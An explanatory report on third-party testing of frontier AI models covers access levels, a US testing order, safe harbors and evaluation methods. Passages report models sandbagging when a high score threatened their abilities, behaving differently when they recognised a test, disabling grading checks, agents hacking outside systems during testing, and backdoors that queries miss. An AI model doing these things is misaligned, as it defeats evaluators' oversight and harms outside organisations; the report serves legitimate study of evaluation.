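The difference affects how much time the testers have. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 March, gives it to trusted partners such as banks and power companies on 31 March, and releases it to the public on 30 April. The government then has the model for 30 days before anyone else outside the company and 60 days before the public. Under the other reading, the partners' early access would have to fit into the same 30 days as the government's testing. But the order sets no minimum for either stage, so "up to 30 days" could mean three, and a developer could release the model to the public within a week of giving it to partners. The order also doesn't explain how the period would work for a company that planned to release a model to everyone at once.

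In other respects the order is narrower than the joint tests of 2024. It covers hacking ability but not biology, safeguards or the automation of AI research. It does not name CAISI, and it gives NIST, CAISI's parent body, only a consulting role. The order also rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing, or government clearance before a developer releases a model.

### The unpublished framework

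The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the public has not seen the resulting framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 3 August the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The following day, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to a White House official, talks about the next steps had begun.

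Companies learned more than the public did. On 4 August, representatives of more than ten firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to a closed meeting with the Office of the National Cyber Director to review the document. The Chinese business outlet Yicai covered the meeting in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Officials told the companies that the government would not, for now, apply the voluntary tests to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and nobody can recall after release. The participants were still discussing whether to meet again to settle details, so the framework may not have been as final as the White House suggested.

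The testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, reached an agreement with the administration that month. But by early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the government runs the tests, which companies take part or whether a bad result has any consequences.

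The word "voluntary" also needs some qualification. In mid-June, two weeks after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a directive that forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. At the end of the month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, and in some cases officials had to approve each partner's access individually. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the system amounted to "soft" compliance. In her view, a company cannot refuse once the White House decides its model is a national security risk. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to evaluate models and to question the basis for the restrictions on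 Anthropic.

In these episodes the government showed that it can stop a release, which weakens the simplest criticism of the order, that it leaves the government powerless. But the order lacks any published rule connecting a test result to such a decision. Without one, developers can't predict how the government will respond, and the public can't judge whether it responded sensibly.

In late September the administration obtained promises from AI companies, as the government had in 2023. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with Trump. The commitment has four points and centres on independent audits and strong internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies keep these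 promises, as the Associated Press noted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### The institutes in late 2026

By early November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. It had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was filling in. The government had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. The center had also stopped publishing its research, including its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and since August Congress had been asking why.

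It is still working on methods. NIST's list of recent announcements includes a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something, open for public comment until 22 February 2027. In the 2024 reports, both institutes named uplift studies as a way to go beyond automatic scores. A model that answers multiple-choice questions about laboratory work better than an expert may still be of little use to a novice at the bench, and the only direct way to find out is to have novices try it. The same list includes another joint exercise by CAISI and UK AISI, so their cooperation continued after both had changed their names.

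UK AISI still tests frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos models in 2026. Its concerns now go beyond whether a model can solve a hacking puzzle when told to. Shortly before the White House meeting in August, it published test results and warned that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and had carried out attacks on their own initiative. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed that some of their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing.

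## Access: what evaluators must be able to see and do

Before release, outside testers can examine only what the developer provides. Anderljung and colleagues list nine kinds of access in an appendix to their paper, and each lets an evaluator answer a different question.

- Sampling: what does the model do when people use it? Evaluators need to send prompts automatically and in large numbers, because a fault that appears once in a thousand answers will rarely turn up by hand. They should also be able to change how the model picks its words and see the probability it gives to each possible next word.
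- Fine-tuning: what could the model do after a little more training? Red-teamers need this to find the full range of its abilities.
- The base model: what abilities lie beneath the safeguards? The aim is to test a version without safety measures, so a helpful-only version can serve the same purpose. Evaluators can query either one over the internet without receiving the weights.
- Model families and earlier versions: how fast are abilities growing, and what will the next model be able to do? Evaluators can compare models that differ in size, data or training, but developers often withdraw the older ones.
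- Internals: why does the model behave as it does? Evaluators study the signals inside the network. Anderljung and colleagues thought in 2023 that the methods for doing this were in their infancy.
- Training data: what could the model have learned? A good description of the sources, and of what the developer removed, may be enough.
- The whole deployed system: how will the product behave in customers' hands, with its filters and tools attached?
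- Data from third parties, such as social media companies: what is the model doing to the world?
- Background information: where should evaluators look, and does the developer's account hold up? This includes the training method, the computing power used and the results of internal tests.

US AISI and UK AISI used some of this access in their joint test of o1 in 2024. They could set the model's "temperature", which controls how random its choice of words is, and they picked the setting that worked best in simple trials. They could compare o1 with older models because those models were still commercially available.

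Access to training data has also been useful. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes how outside researchers examined widely used datasets and found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. This material would have been hard to find by questioning a finished model.

### Black, grey and white boxes

Casper and colleagues sort access to the model itself into three grades, using terms from software testing. With black-box access, evaluators send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can see and change everything inside the model, including its weights and its activations (the signals that pass through the network). Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities of possible next words. Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" access to mean access to information about how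 the developer built and deployed the model, such as code, data, documents and internal test results.

These labels are inexact. Casper and colleagues say fine-tuning requires white-box access or something close to it, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. It classifies helpful-only versions as black-box, since the evaluator still only sends text and reads the reply. "Black-box access" can therefore mean access to the public product or to a version with no safeguards, and tests of the two can give very different results. This ambiguity is a good reason for evaluators to publish what access they had along with their findings, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

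Charnock and colleagues wrote their classification partly because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. They separate access to the model, information about it, and the time available for testing, and combine these into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
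| AL1 | Queries before release; versions from different points in training; a helpful-only version; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt and tools; topics in the training data; brief statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, control over sampling, word probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1 plus details of tool settings and of how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
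| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to internals and filters, and fine-tuning towards goals the evaluator defines | AL2 plus a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and the filters' thresholds | More than 20 business days | Models whose release depends on the results |

Even AL1, which Charnock and colleagues consider the minimum the European code requires, is fairly demanding. It includes access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Reading it can help an evaluator tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it was refusing or holding back. AL1 also includes much more information about safeguards than about anything else. For the company's internal tests, a short assurance is enough. OpenAI, for instance, told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results.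 At AL3, an evaluator would read the company's test reports and transcripts and could judge for itself whether the results agreed.

A developer can offer a high level of one kind of access and a low level of another, so a single grade for the whole arrangement can hide gaps. An uneven arrangement can make sense, since word probabilities can give a precise result from fewer samples, which partly makes up for a short test. But Charnock and colleagues warn that one kind of access often can't replace another. A hidden backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it meets a secret trigger, may be very hard to find by sending queries, even for an evaluator who has read all the training data. Extensive technical documents are also of little use to a team with only a few days to read them.

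### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 questions whose answers would help someone make a biological weapon. The model can answer 70% of them correctly, but the released version refuses 95% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the model is equally likely to refuse any question and that the helpful-only version never refuses.

| | Released version | Helpful-only version |
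|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 950 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 35 | 700 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 300 |

An evaluator with access only to the released version sees 35 correct answers, or 3.5%. The evaluator could correctly conclude that the product rarely gives dangerous help to someone who asks directly, but would underestimate the model's knowledge of biological weapons by a factor of 20 if they treated the score as a measure of it.

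A careful evaluator might notice that 35 of the 50 answers were correct and guess a true figure of about 70%. That works here only because refusals are equally likely for every question. A real model would probably refuse the most dangerous questions more reliably, so an evaluator could learn little from its other answers about how well it could answer those.

A second model might never refuse but know only 3.5% of the answers. In a test of the released versions, both models would give 35 correct answers. If someone found a jailbreak that cut refusals to 50%, the first model would give 350 correct answers. If thieves stole the weights and trained away the refusals, it would give 700. The second model would still give 35 in either case. A test of the released versions can't distinguish the two models, though the first needs far stronger safeguards and better protection against theft.

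The evaluator needs both the helpful-only version, to learn how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed, and the finished product, to learn how easily they fail. The helpful-only version's score of 70% doesn't measure how well the safeguards work.

A helpful-only version can also mislead if the developer has tried to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. It may answer every question and get most of them wrong, even though the knowledge is still there in some form. To check whether it is, an evaluator needs deeper access to the model.

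### Evidence that deeper access finds more

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper in early 2024, publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had relied mainly on black-box access. The paper surveys earlier research and reports no new experiments. They mainly argue that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so a test that finds no failures proves very little. Black-box testers also can't study a model separately from its filters, so they may not know whether the model or a filter stopped a harmful answer.

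Looking inside a model could provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for signs of flattery, while a white-box tester can check whether the model's internal signals differ between conservative and liberal users. If nobody can tell the two groups apart from those signals, the model has no basis for treating them differently. This argument depends on a good enough method for reading the signals, and Casper and colleagues admit that current methods are imperfect.

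*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for a useful audit. The results come from the system itself and match how it would behave in practice. The same test also works on models with quite different designs, and the developer runs fewer risks by allowing it. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' case, since an audit can go beyond the minimum. But it counts against arrangements in which evaluators only read the developer's documents and don't test the model.

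Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested the value of deeper access. They used eight methods to make a small open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, forget hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that another team had published, for a total of 65 models. They then tried 11 ways of restoring the knowledge. Five changed only the text that the model received, and the other six changed its weights or internal signals. Some of the text-based methods used information from inside the model to choose the text, so a strictly black-box tester would have had even more difficulty.

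The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score about 25%. The most successful forgetting method brought this down to 26% while leaving the model's other abilities largely intact. The best attempt to recover the knowledge using text alone raised the score only to 28%, so a tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Changing the model itself raised the score to 66%. One forgetting method resisted these attempts fairly well, with a score of 36% after the strongest one, but it had damaged the model so badly that its writing was often not fluent.

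Fine-tuning was especially effective. Che and colleagues used no more than 128 examples and 16 training steps, and the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best text-based method on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of the 65, fine-tuning also matched or beat a private text-based method belonging to UK AISI, which only the co-authors from the institute could see.

Fine-tuning a model with public weights measures its danger directly, because anyone can do the same. Che and colleagues note that Meta mentions no such tests in its published accounts of testing Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release. Outsiders can't change a closed model's weights unless the developer allows fine-tuning or someone steals them. For such a model, fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what some future jailbreak might bring out, and it may overstate the danger. Tampering results also help somewhat in predicting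 a model's worst response to text-based attacks. When Che and colleagues added them to the results of text-based attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

All 65 models came from one small model, and frontier models may behave differently. Fine-tuning could also teach a model new facts instead of recovering old ones, though 128 examples seems far too few to explain a gain of 40 percentage points. On the original model, from which nobody had removed anything, the best text-based method did slightly better than tampering (75% to 71%). This suggests that deeper access was valuable in this experiment mainly because the developers of the altered models had hidden something. An outside evaluator usually can't know in advance whether a developer has done so.

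### The objection from security and trade secrets

The strongest reason for a developer to limit access is that it can't undo a leak of the weights. An expert can also work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version of the model to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator's findings, such as a list of ways around a company's filters, can be dangerous too if they leak.

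In 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite this leak in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers and three of the ASPIRE authors. Google supported the project.

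Hurel and colleagues rate seven security risks for each type of access, from sending queries to controlling the computers that run the model. They rate permission to change the model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, as the riskiest. Sending queries is among the least risky, but a rival could still use a very large number of answers to train a copy of the model. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access, not that an attack is likely. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical.

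The kind of access that revealed the most in Che and colleagues' experiment is therefore also among those that worry security experts most. But much of the danger depends on how the developer provides that access. Meta lost control of LLaMA because it sent the weights out. With structured access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the evaluator works through an interface that performs only permitted operations. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 this way. An evaluator can fine-tune a separate copy, which the developer later deletes, without changing the version customers use.

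Casper and colleagues describe a more generous form, "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any analysis they like on the model but can't copy it. They also describe letting evaluators develop tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. Designing a good interface is difficult because some results of a white-box analysis would let an evaluator reconstruct the weights. They suggest that developers should be able to object to particular requests and have someone settle the dispute. Independence matters here because a developer that settled its own objections could block any test it disliked.

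Another option is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that runs agreed code while keeping the data inside hidden, even from the machine's owner. A developer could put a model in one, and an evaluator could add its private test questions, without either seeing what the other had supplied. Charnock and colleagues think such tools could allow deeper access, but they report that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Privacy tools in general also need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large models.

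Evaluators can also work at the developer's offices, on computers that prevent them from taking anything away. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditors likewise see confidential accounts under contracts and professional rules. Casper and colleagues also suggest that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI developers regularly hire researchers from one another. This is a fair point about know-how but less convincing about weights, because every additional person with access is someone else a spy can bribe or deceive.

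Hurel and colleagues add more ordinary precautions, such as hardware security keys, passwords that expire when the test ends, and access limited to what the test requires. They also want developers to review the pattern of an evaluator's queries to catch theft, but a developer who sees the queries may learn what the test measures and could train the next model to pass it. Ziosi and colleagues call the need to protect both developers and evaluators "mutual privacy". In April 2026 they listed it as largely unexplored and found no consensus on how to combine deep access with protection against theft and misuse.

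These measures only partly address the danger shown by an incident in August 2026. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports Meta's disclosure that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system because an independent testing company had set something up wrongly. Keeping the weights on Meta's servers would not necessarily have prevented this, because the model did the damage through its internet connection. Evaluators need to contain capable agents properly during testing, even if they can see little of the model's internals.

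The security objection justifies strict conditions on deep access, but not a general refusal. Developers can supply a helpful-only version or fine-tuning through an interface, and Charnock and colleagues judge AL2 clearly feasible for the companies. Developers have a stronger case for refusing unrestricted white-box access, because the protective tools for it are less mature.

The objection is probably also weaker for government institutes than for small private firms. The RUSI report considers only evaluation companies and independent researchers. Governments can vet their staff and test in classified facilities, as CAISI's 2026 agreements allow. But a government body that held several companies' secrets would be an attractive target for spies.

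### What the institutes have received

The version of o1 that the institutes tested in 2024 was missing safeguards and had tool faults. The missing safeguards made dangerous abilities easier to measure, because refusals interfere with testing, but the tool faults could have hidden some of o1's ability. To judge both the abilities and the safeguards, the institutes would have needed a fully working helpful-only version and the finished product. The agent tests needed only black-box access.

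Developers supplied considerably more in 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes received access to its systems at various stages of development. This allowed them to test repeatedly instead of only in the last days before a release. OpenAI gave details of its work with UK AISI, which in May 2025 began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The institute received:

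- helpful-only versions of models, with certain guardrails removed;
- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not made public;
- the company's internal policy guidance on biological misuse;
- the chain of thought of the models that OpenAI uses as safety monitors;
- the ability to have some protections switched off selectively.

When some protections are switched off, testers can study the remaining ones separately, which Casper and colleagues had said a black-box tester could not do. Both institutes also received details of how safeguards worked, lists of known weaknesses and filter scores for particular messages, according to Charnock and colleagues, who treat this access as evidence of what AL2 looks like in practice.

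The access to reasoning covered a monitor's chain of thought, which shows why the monitor passed or flagged a conversation and helps testers find gaps in the protection. OpenAI did not list GPT-5's own chain of thought among the things it had shared, and only that could show whether GPT-5 was holding back in a test. However, Charnock and colleagues cite METR's work as a recent case in which an outside evaluator could read a model's reasoning, so developers have been willing to share it with at least one private body.

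Most of the detailed access in 2025 concerned safeguards. UK AISI says it does this work to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. The second purpose may explain why companies were so forthcoming. When a tester breaks through a filter, the developer learns of a fault it can repair, usually without delaying the product for long. Developers have less to gain from helping testers find a new dangerous ability, since that may give the government a reason to hold back the release.

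The clearest evidence from 2026 is CAISI's May announcement that developers frequently supplied models with reduced safeguards or none. Such access fills the most important gap in the invented example, although "frequently" allows for exceptions.

There is much less evidence of deeper access. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. They also found no sign that a frontier company had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. The US government's testing framework of August 2026 may provide for deeper access, but the administration has not published it. CAISI is freer to examine the internals of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public, than those of the American models whose developers have signed agreements with it.

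The institutes' access has improved considerably since 2024. They can test models without safeguards and study some of the safeguards closely, two things the o1 test could not properly combine. The most serious remaining gap may be fine-tuning, which ARC also lacked when it tested GPT-4. Neither company's account of its work in 2025 mentions fine-tuning, although developers already sell it for some of their models and could offer it to the institutes without handing over weights.

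## Searching attitude: looking for unknown faults beyond standard tests

Even the right to fine-tune a model is of little use to an evaluator who only runs the usual tests. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want evaluators to have a "searching attitude", meaning they try to discover faults and abilities that nobody has listed yet. Evaluators need some reward for finding them, and the freedom to look without the developer suing them or closing their accounts. In this account, the ideal evaluator is more like a scientist trying to learn something new than an auditor measuring a system against best practice.

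### Breaking and stretching

The work involves both "breaking" and "stretching" a model. Breaking means getting it to behave badly, for example to deceive a user or answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Stretching means finding the most it can do. Breaking requires the finished product, while stretching usually works better on a helpful-only version.

An evaluator who can't break a model may not have had the right idea, and one who is stretching a model may find that it holds back. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests how models behave, examined an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model reports that Apollo found evidence that the model deliberately did worse when hints in the task suggested that a high score would lead someone to remove the ability.

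A searching evaluator looks for faults beyond those covered by standard tests, and reports failed attacks as well as the faults found. This doesn't require hostility to the developer, which would give the evaluator a reason to exaggerate faults and leave out failed attacks. It also differs from thoroughness, because an evaluator could put 5,000 standard questions to a model ten times each, check every score by hand, and still learn nothing about a danger that the questions don't cover.

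### What benchmarks miss

Anderljung and colleagues object to relying on benchmarks alone, though they accept that benchmarks are easy to standardise and that many are highly informative. For many risks, including biological weapons, benchmarks were still in development in 2023. Developers can game existing benchmarks, which also become too easy as models improve and may not resemble real use.

When Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 plainly harmful requests, it judged 99.29% of the responses harmless, compared with 98.22% for the earlier Sonnet 4. The company acknowledged that this test was becoming "saturated", meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between good models. Such a test can still show that a new model has become worse, but the remaining danger lies mostly in less obvious cases, and Anthropic put more effort into ambiguous requests and longer conversations. In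 2024, US AISI chose practical biology questions over textbook ones for a similar reason. Models already did about as well as human experts on many knowledge tests, so a slightly higher score would have been poor evidence of greater risk.

A developer can also benefit from a benchmark's weaknesses without meaning to cheat. If the questions and answers are on the internet, they may end up in the training data, and the model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out itself. US AISI and UK AISI looked for this in their 2024 test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet by comparing its results on public and private hacking tasks. The model did slightly worse on the private tasks, as it would if some of the public ones had been in its training data. There were too few tasks to be sure, and the two groups differed in other ways, but UK AISI thought its broad conclusions held up.

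### Cars and models that recognise a test

Anderljung and colleagues cite the case of Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. Repeating the official test more carefully would not have exposed this, because the cars did pass it. An inspector had to measure the exhaust under conditions that the cars would not detect as a test, such as an ordinary drive.

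A language model may behave differently in tests even if nobody designed it to. Its training data includes a great deal of text about AI testing, and test scenarios often look artificial. Researchers call a model's ability to detect that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

Both UK AISI and Apollo found evaluation awareness when they tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In UK AISI's scenarios, the model remarked without prompting that it might be in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo counted unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. The model did not practise strategic deception in any of Apollo's tasks, while the comparison models did so up to 12% of the time on some tasks. But Apollo also found that the model was sometimes more honest when its written reasoning showed that it suspected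 a test. Apollo therefore said it could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the low deception rate.

Anthropic treated the finding as an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic, but it kept its favourable view of the model. Most of the scenarios that aroused suspicion would also have looked odd to a human reader, and many less obvious ones aroused none. The company also saw no sharp difference between the model's behaviour in tests and in early trials with real users. These are reasonable points, but a trial with a limited number of users may not include the rare situations that the artificial scenarios were meant to create.

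When UK AISI staff directly asked Sonnet 4.5 whether a situation was a test, it did no better than its predecessors. The model had become more likely to mention its suspicions, but no better at telling tests from real use, so a model's silence is weak evidence that it has not noticed a test.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at UK AISI, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of model activity, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model will rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.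 However, the models differed in more than age, since the Anthropic comparison ran from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to a large one, Claude Opus 4.6.

Li and colleagues did not measure whether models act on this ability, and the other evidence, summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), is mixed. In one study, adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. In another, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The problem has already affected at least one assessment. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which cites an Anthropic document from the same year, an outside evaluator declined to issue a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Declining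 was probably honest, but it meant the public had no outside verdict.

Adjusting a model's internal signals may stop it from behaving differently when it recognises a test. Researchers trained a model to show this behaviour, then adjusted its signals until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. An evaluator who can only send prompts can't make these adjustments.

### Ten fixed tests or a bounty

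Suppose a developer knows which ten tests evaluators will run. It trains its model until the model passes all ten and fixes nothing else. One evaluator, Ann, has a contract to run the ten tests and report the scores. Another, Ben, earns a fee for every serious fault he finds and may use any method.

Ann reports that the model passed all ten tests. Her report is accurate, but she would have written the same one about a completely safe model, so it doesn't help a regulator judge whether this model is safe. Ben skips the ten tests because the developer has already fixed whatever they would find. He tries unusual languages, long conversations and tools that the tests leave out, and he reports four serious faults. He would probably have found fewer on a safe model, so his report does help the regulator.

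Ben's report also has weaknesses. It doesn't show how often ordinary users would meet the four faults, or whether last year's model had them too. If he had found nothing, the regulator could not have told whether the model was sound or Ben was unlucky. His fee also gives him a reason to present one fault as three, so somebody has to define a "serious fault" before he starts. Ann's tests would better show whether next year's model had become worse at something they cover.

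The two kinds of work are most useful in sequence. Once Ben has found a fault, Ann can turn it into a fixed test, measure how often the fault occurs and run the test on every later model. Something like this already happens. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Lama Ahmad, who managed outside red-teaming at OpenAI, described red-teaming at a 2024 workshop as a source of new evaluations. But once a test exists, the developer can train the next model on it, so someone like Ben has to keep looking.

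### The case for standard methods

Exploratory work is hard to reproduce. Two skilled people may spend a week on the same model and find different faults, and nobody can say from their reports whether this model is safer than the last one. A developer can also dismiss a result that nobody else can repeat.

The best official case for standard methods comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an association of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union that includes the British and American institutes. The network issued its first guidance, *Best Practice*, in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that one aim of agreeing on methods is to make evaluations easier to compare.

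The guidance covers automated tests. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before choosing a test, and to keep full records of the model's inputs and outputs. They should also divide the test questions into three groups that do not overlap:

- a handful for first experiments;
- a larger group, typically 70–80%, for adjusting the prompts and settings;
- the remaining 20–30% for the final score only.

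The network calls tuning on the scored questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

These rules make a score more trustworthy, but they don't help evaluators find dangers that the test leaves out. The network explicitly excludes from its guidance red-teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave, and expert assessment of specialised skills, the areas where searching matters most. It also warns that automatic scoring can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily instead of what they want to know. Models can exploit loopholes, for instance by searching for the answers online or disabling a check that they would fail. The network therefore tells evaluators to read the transcripts, which is a modest form of searching, and to report any sign that a model has recognised the test.

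Anderljung and colleagues propose that standards should specify the objectives of an evaluation and leave the methods open. A standard might require evaluators to establish whether a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, without listing the questions they must ask. This makes it harder for a developer to train for the test, and the standard can stay in use as the technology changes. However, two evaluators could both comply with the standard and reach opposite conclusions.

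The guidance suggests a way to reduce that drawback. The network says evaluators should always judge models' answers by the same criteria but can vary how they elicit them. If the aim is to find the most a model can do, each model may need different prompts. In exploratory work, evaluators could then attack a model however they liked, as long as they agreed in advance on what counts as a success and how to rate its severity. The severity of the results would be comparable even though the methods differed. The results would still depend on the evaluators' skill, so a report should also describe how long the evaluators searched and what they tried without success.

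European rules already partly combine the two demands. According to the network, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires evaluations to be reproducible and to hold up outside the test conditions. Volkswagen's cars would have failed the second requirement, even though they would have met the first. The chapter lists Markus Anderljung, the lead author of the ASPIRE paper, among its vice-chairs.

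### Safe harbors

A safe harbor is a legal or contractual promise that researchers who follow agreed rules will not face penalties for their testing. Anderljung and colleagues recommend it because fear of liability pushes evaluators towards checklists. An evaluator who completed an accepted checklist has a defence if something later goes wrong, but one who tried something new may not.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers for two commitments to researchers who test released models without an invitation. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. The second matters because nobody can test a closed model without an account. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, developers could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide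 who qualifies, or they could explain suspensions and allow appeals.

Longpre and colleagues reported that companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning. They also warned that researchers who are unsure how companies will react might study milder attacks instead of more dangerous ones. They based this concern on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Their finding about company policy was firmer. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, none of the seven leading developers they assessed offered comprehensive protection.

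Adoption since then has been partial. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. All five banned abuse of their platforms, and these bans often covered getting around a model's guardrails, which is what red-teamers try to do.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to report software flaws, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. The announcement named Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but did not name any company that had adopted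 the safe harbor.

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly kept tighter control, as CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (2026) describes. OpenAI chooses its outside red-teamers and the work it commissions from them, which in some cases is as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish flaws but wants to coordinate the timing, and it asks them to do no more than is necessary to prove that a flaw exists. That rule makes sense for probing a company's servers, but it fits poorly with stretching a model to find out how far an ability goes.

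Security research has more legal protection than AI safety research. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. For example, showing that a model gives racist advice may not count as finding a security flaw. *FLARE-AI* (2026) reports that US copyright exemptions give limited protection for research on locked systems, and that the European Union and the OECD promote immunity for researchers who follow authorised disclosure rules.

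In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still discussing safe harbors as something for future legislation. They would protect only researchers who disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Until such a law passes, they argue, a developer could publish explicit permission to test its models and promise not to retaliate. Developers' reluctance is therefore a bigger obstacle than legal difficulty.

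### Competing teams

Anderljung and colleagues also suggest having several independent teams work on the same model and, ideally, rewarding those that expose flaws. If three teams each have an independent 40% chance of finding a particular fault, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Teams that use the same methods will tend to miss the same faults, and the benefit could almost disappear. A regulator should therefore choose teams that think differently, even if one is weaker than the rest.

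Two separate teams ran the joint tests of 2024, but they did not compete. US AISI and UK AISI report that the American institute borrowed one of UK AISI's private attacks. Sharing helps the weaker team catch up and saves time when access is short, but it also makes the two searches more alike. The tests of Sonnet 4.5 better show what separate teams can add. UK AISI and Apollo used different scenarios and got very different percentages, yet both found that the model mentioned being tested far more often than earlier models did. An oddity in one team's scenarios is unlikely to explain both results.

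### How hard the institutes have searched

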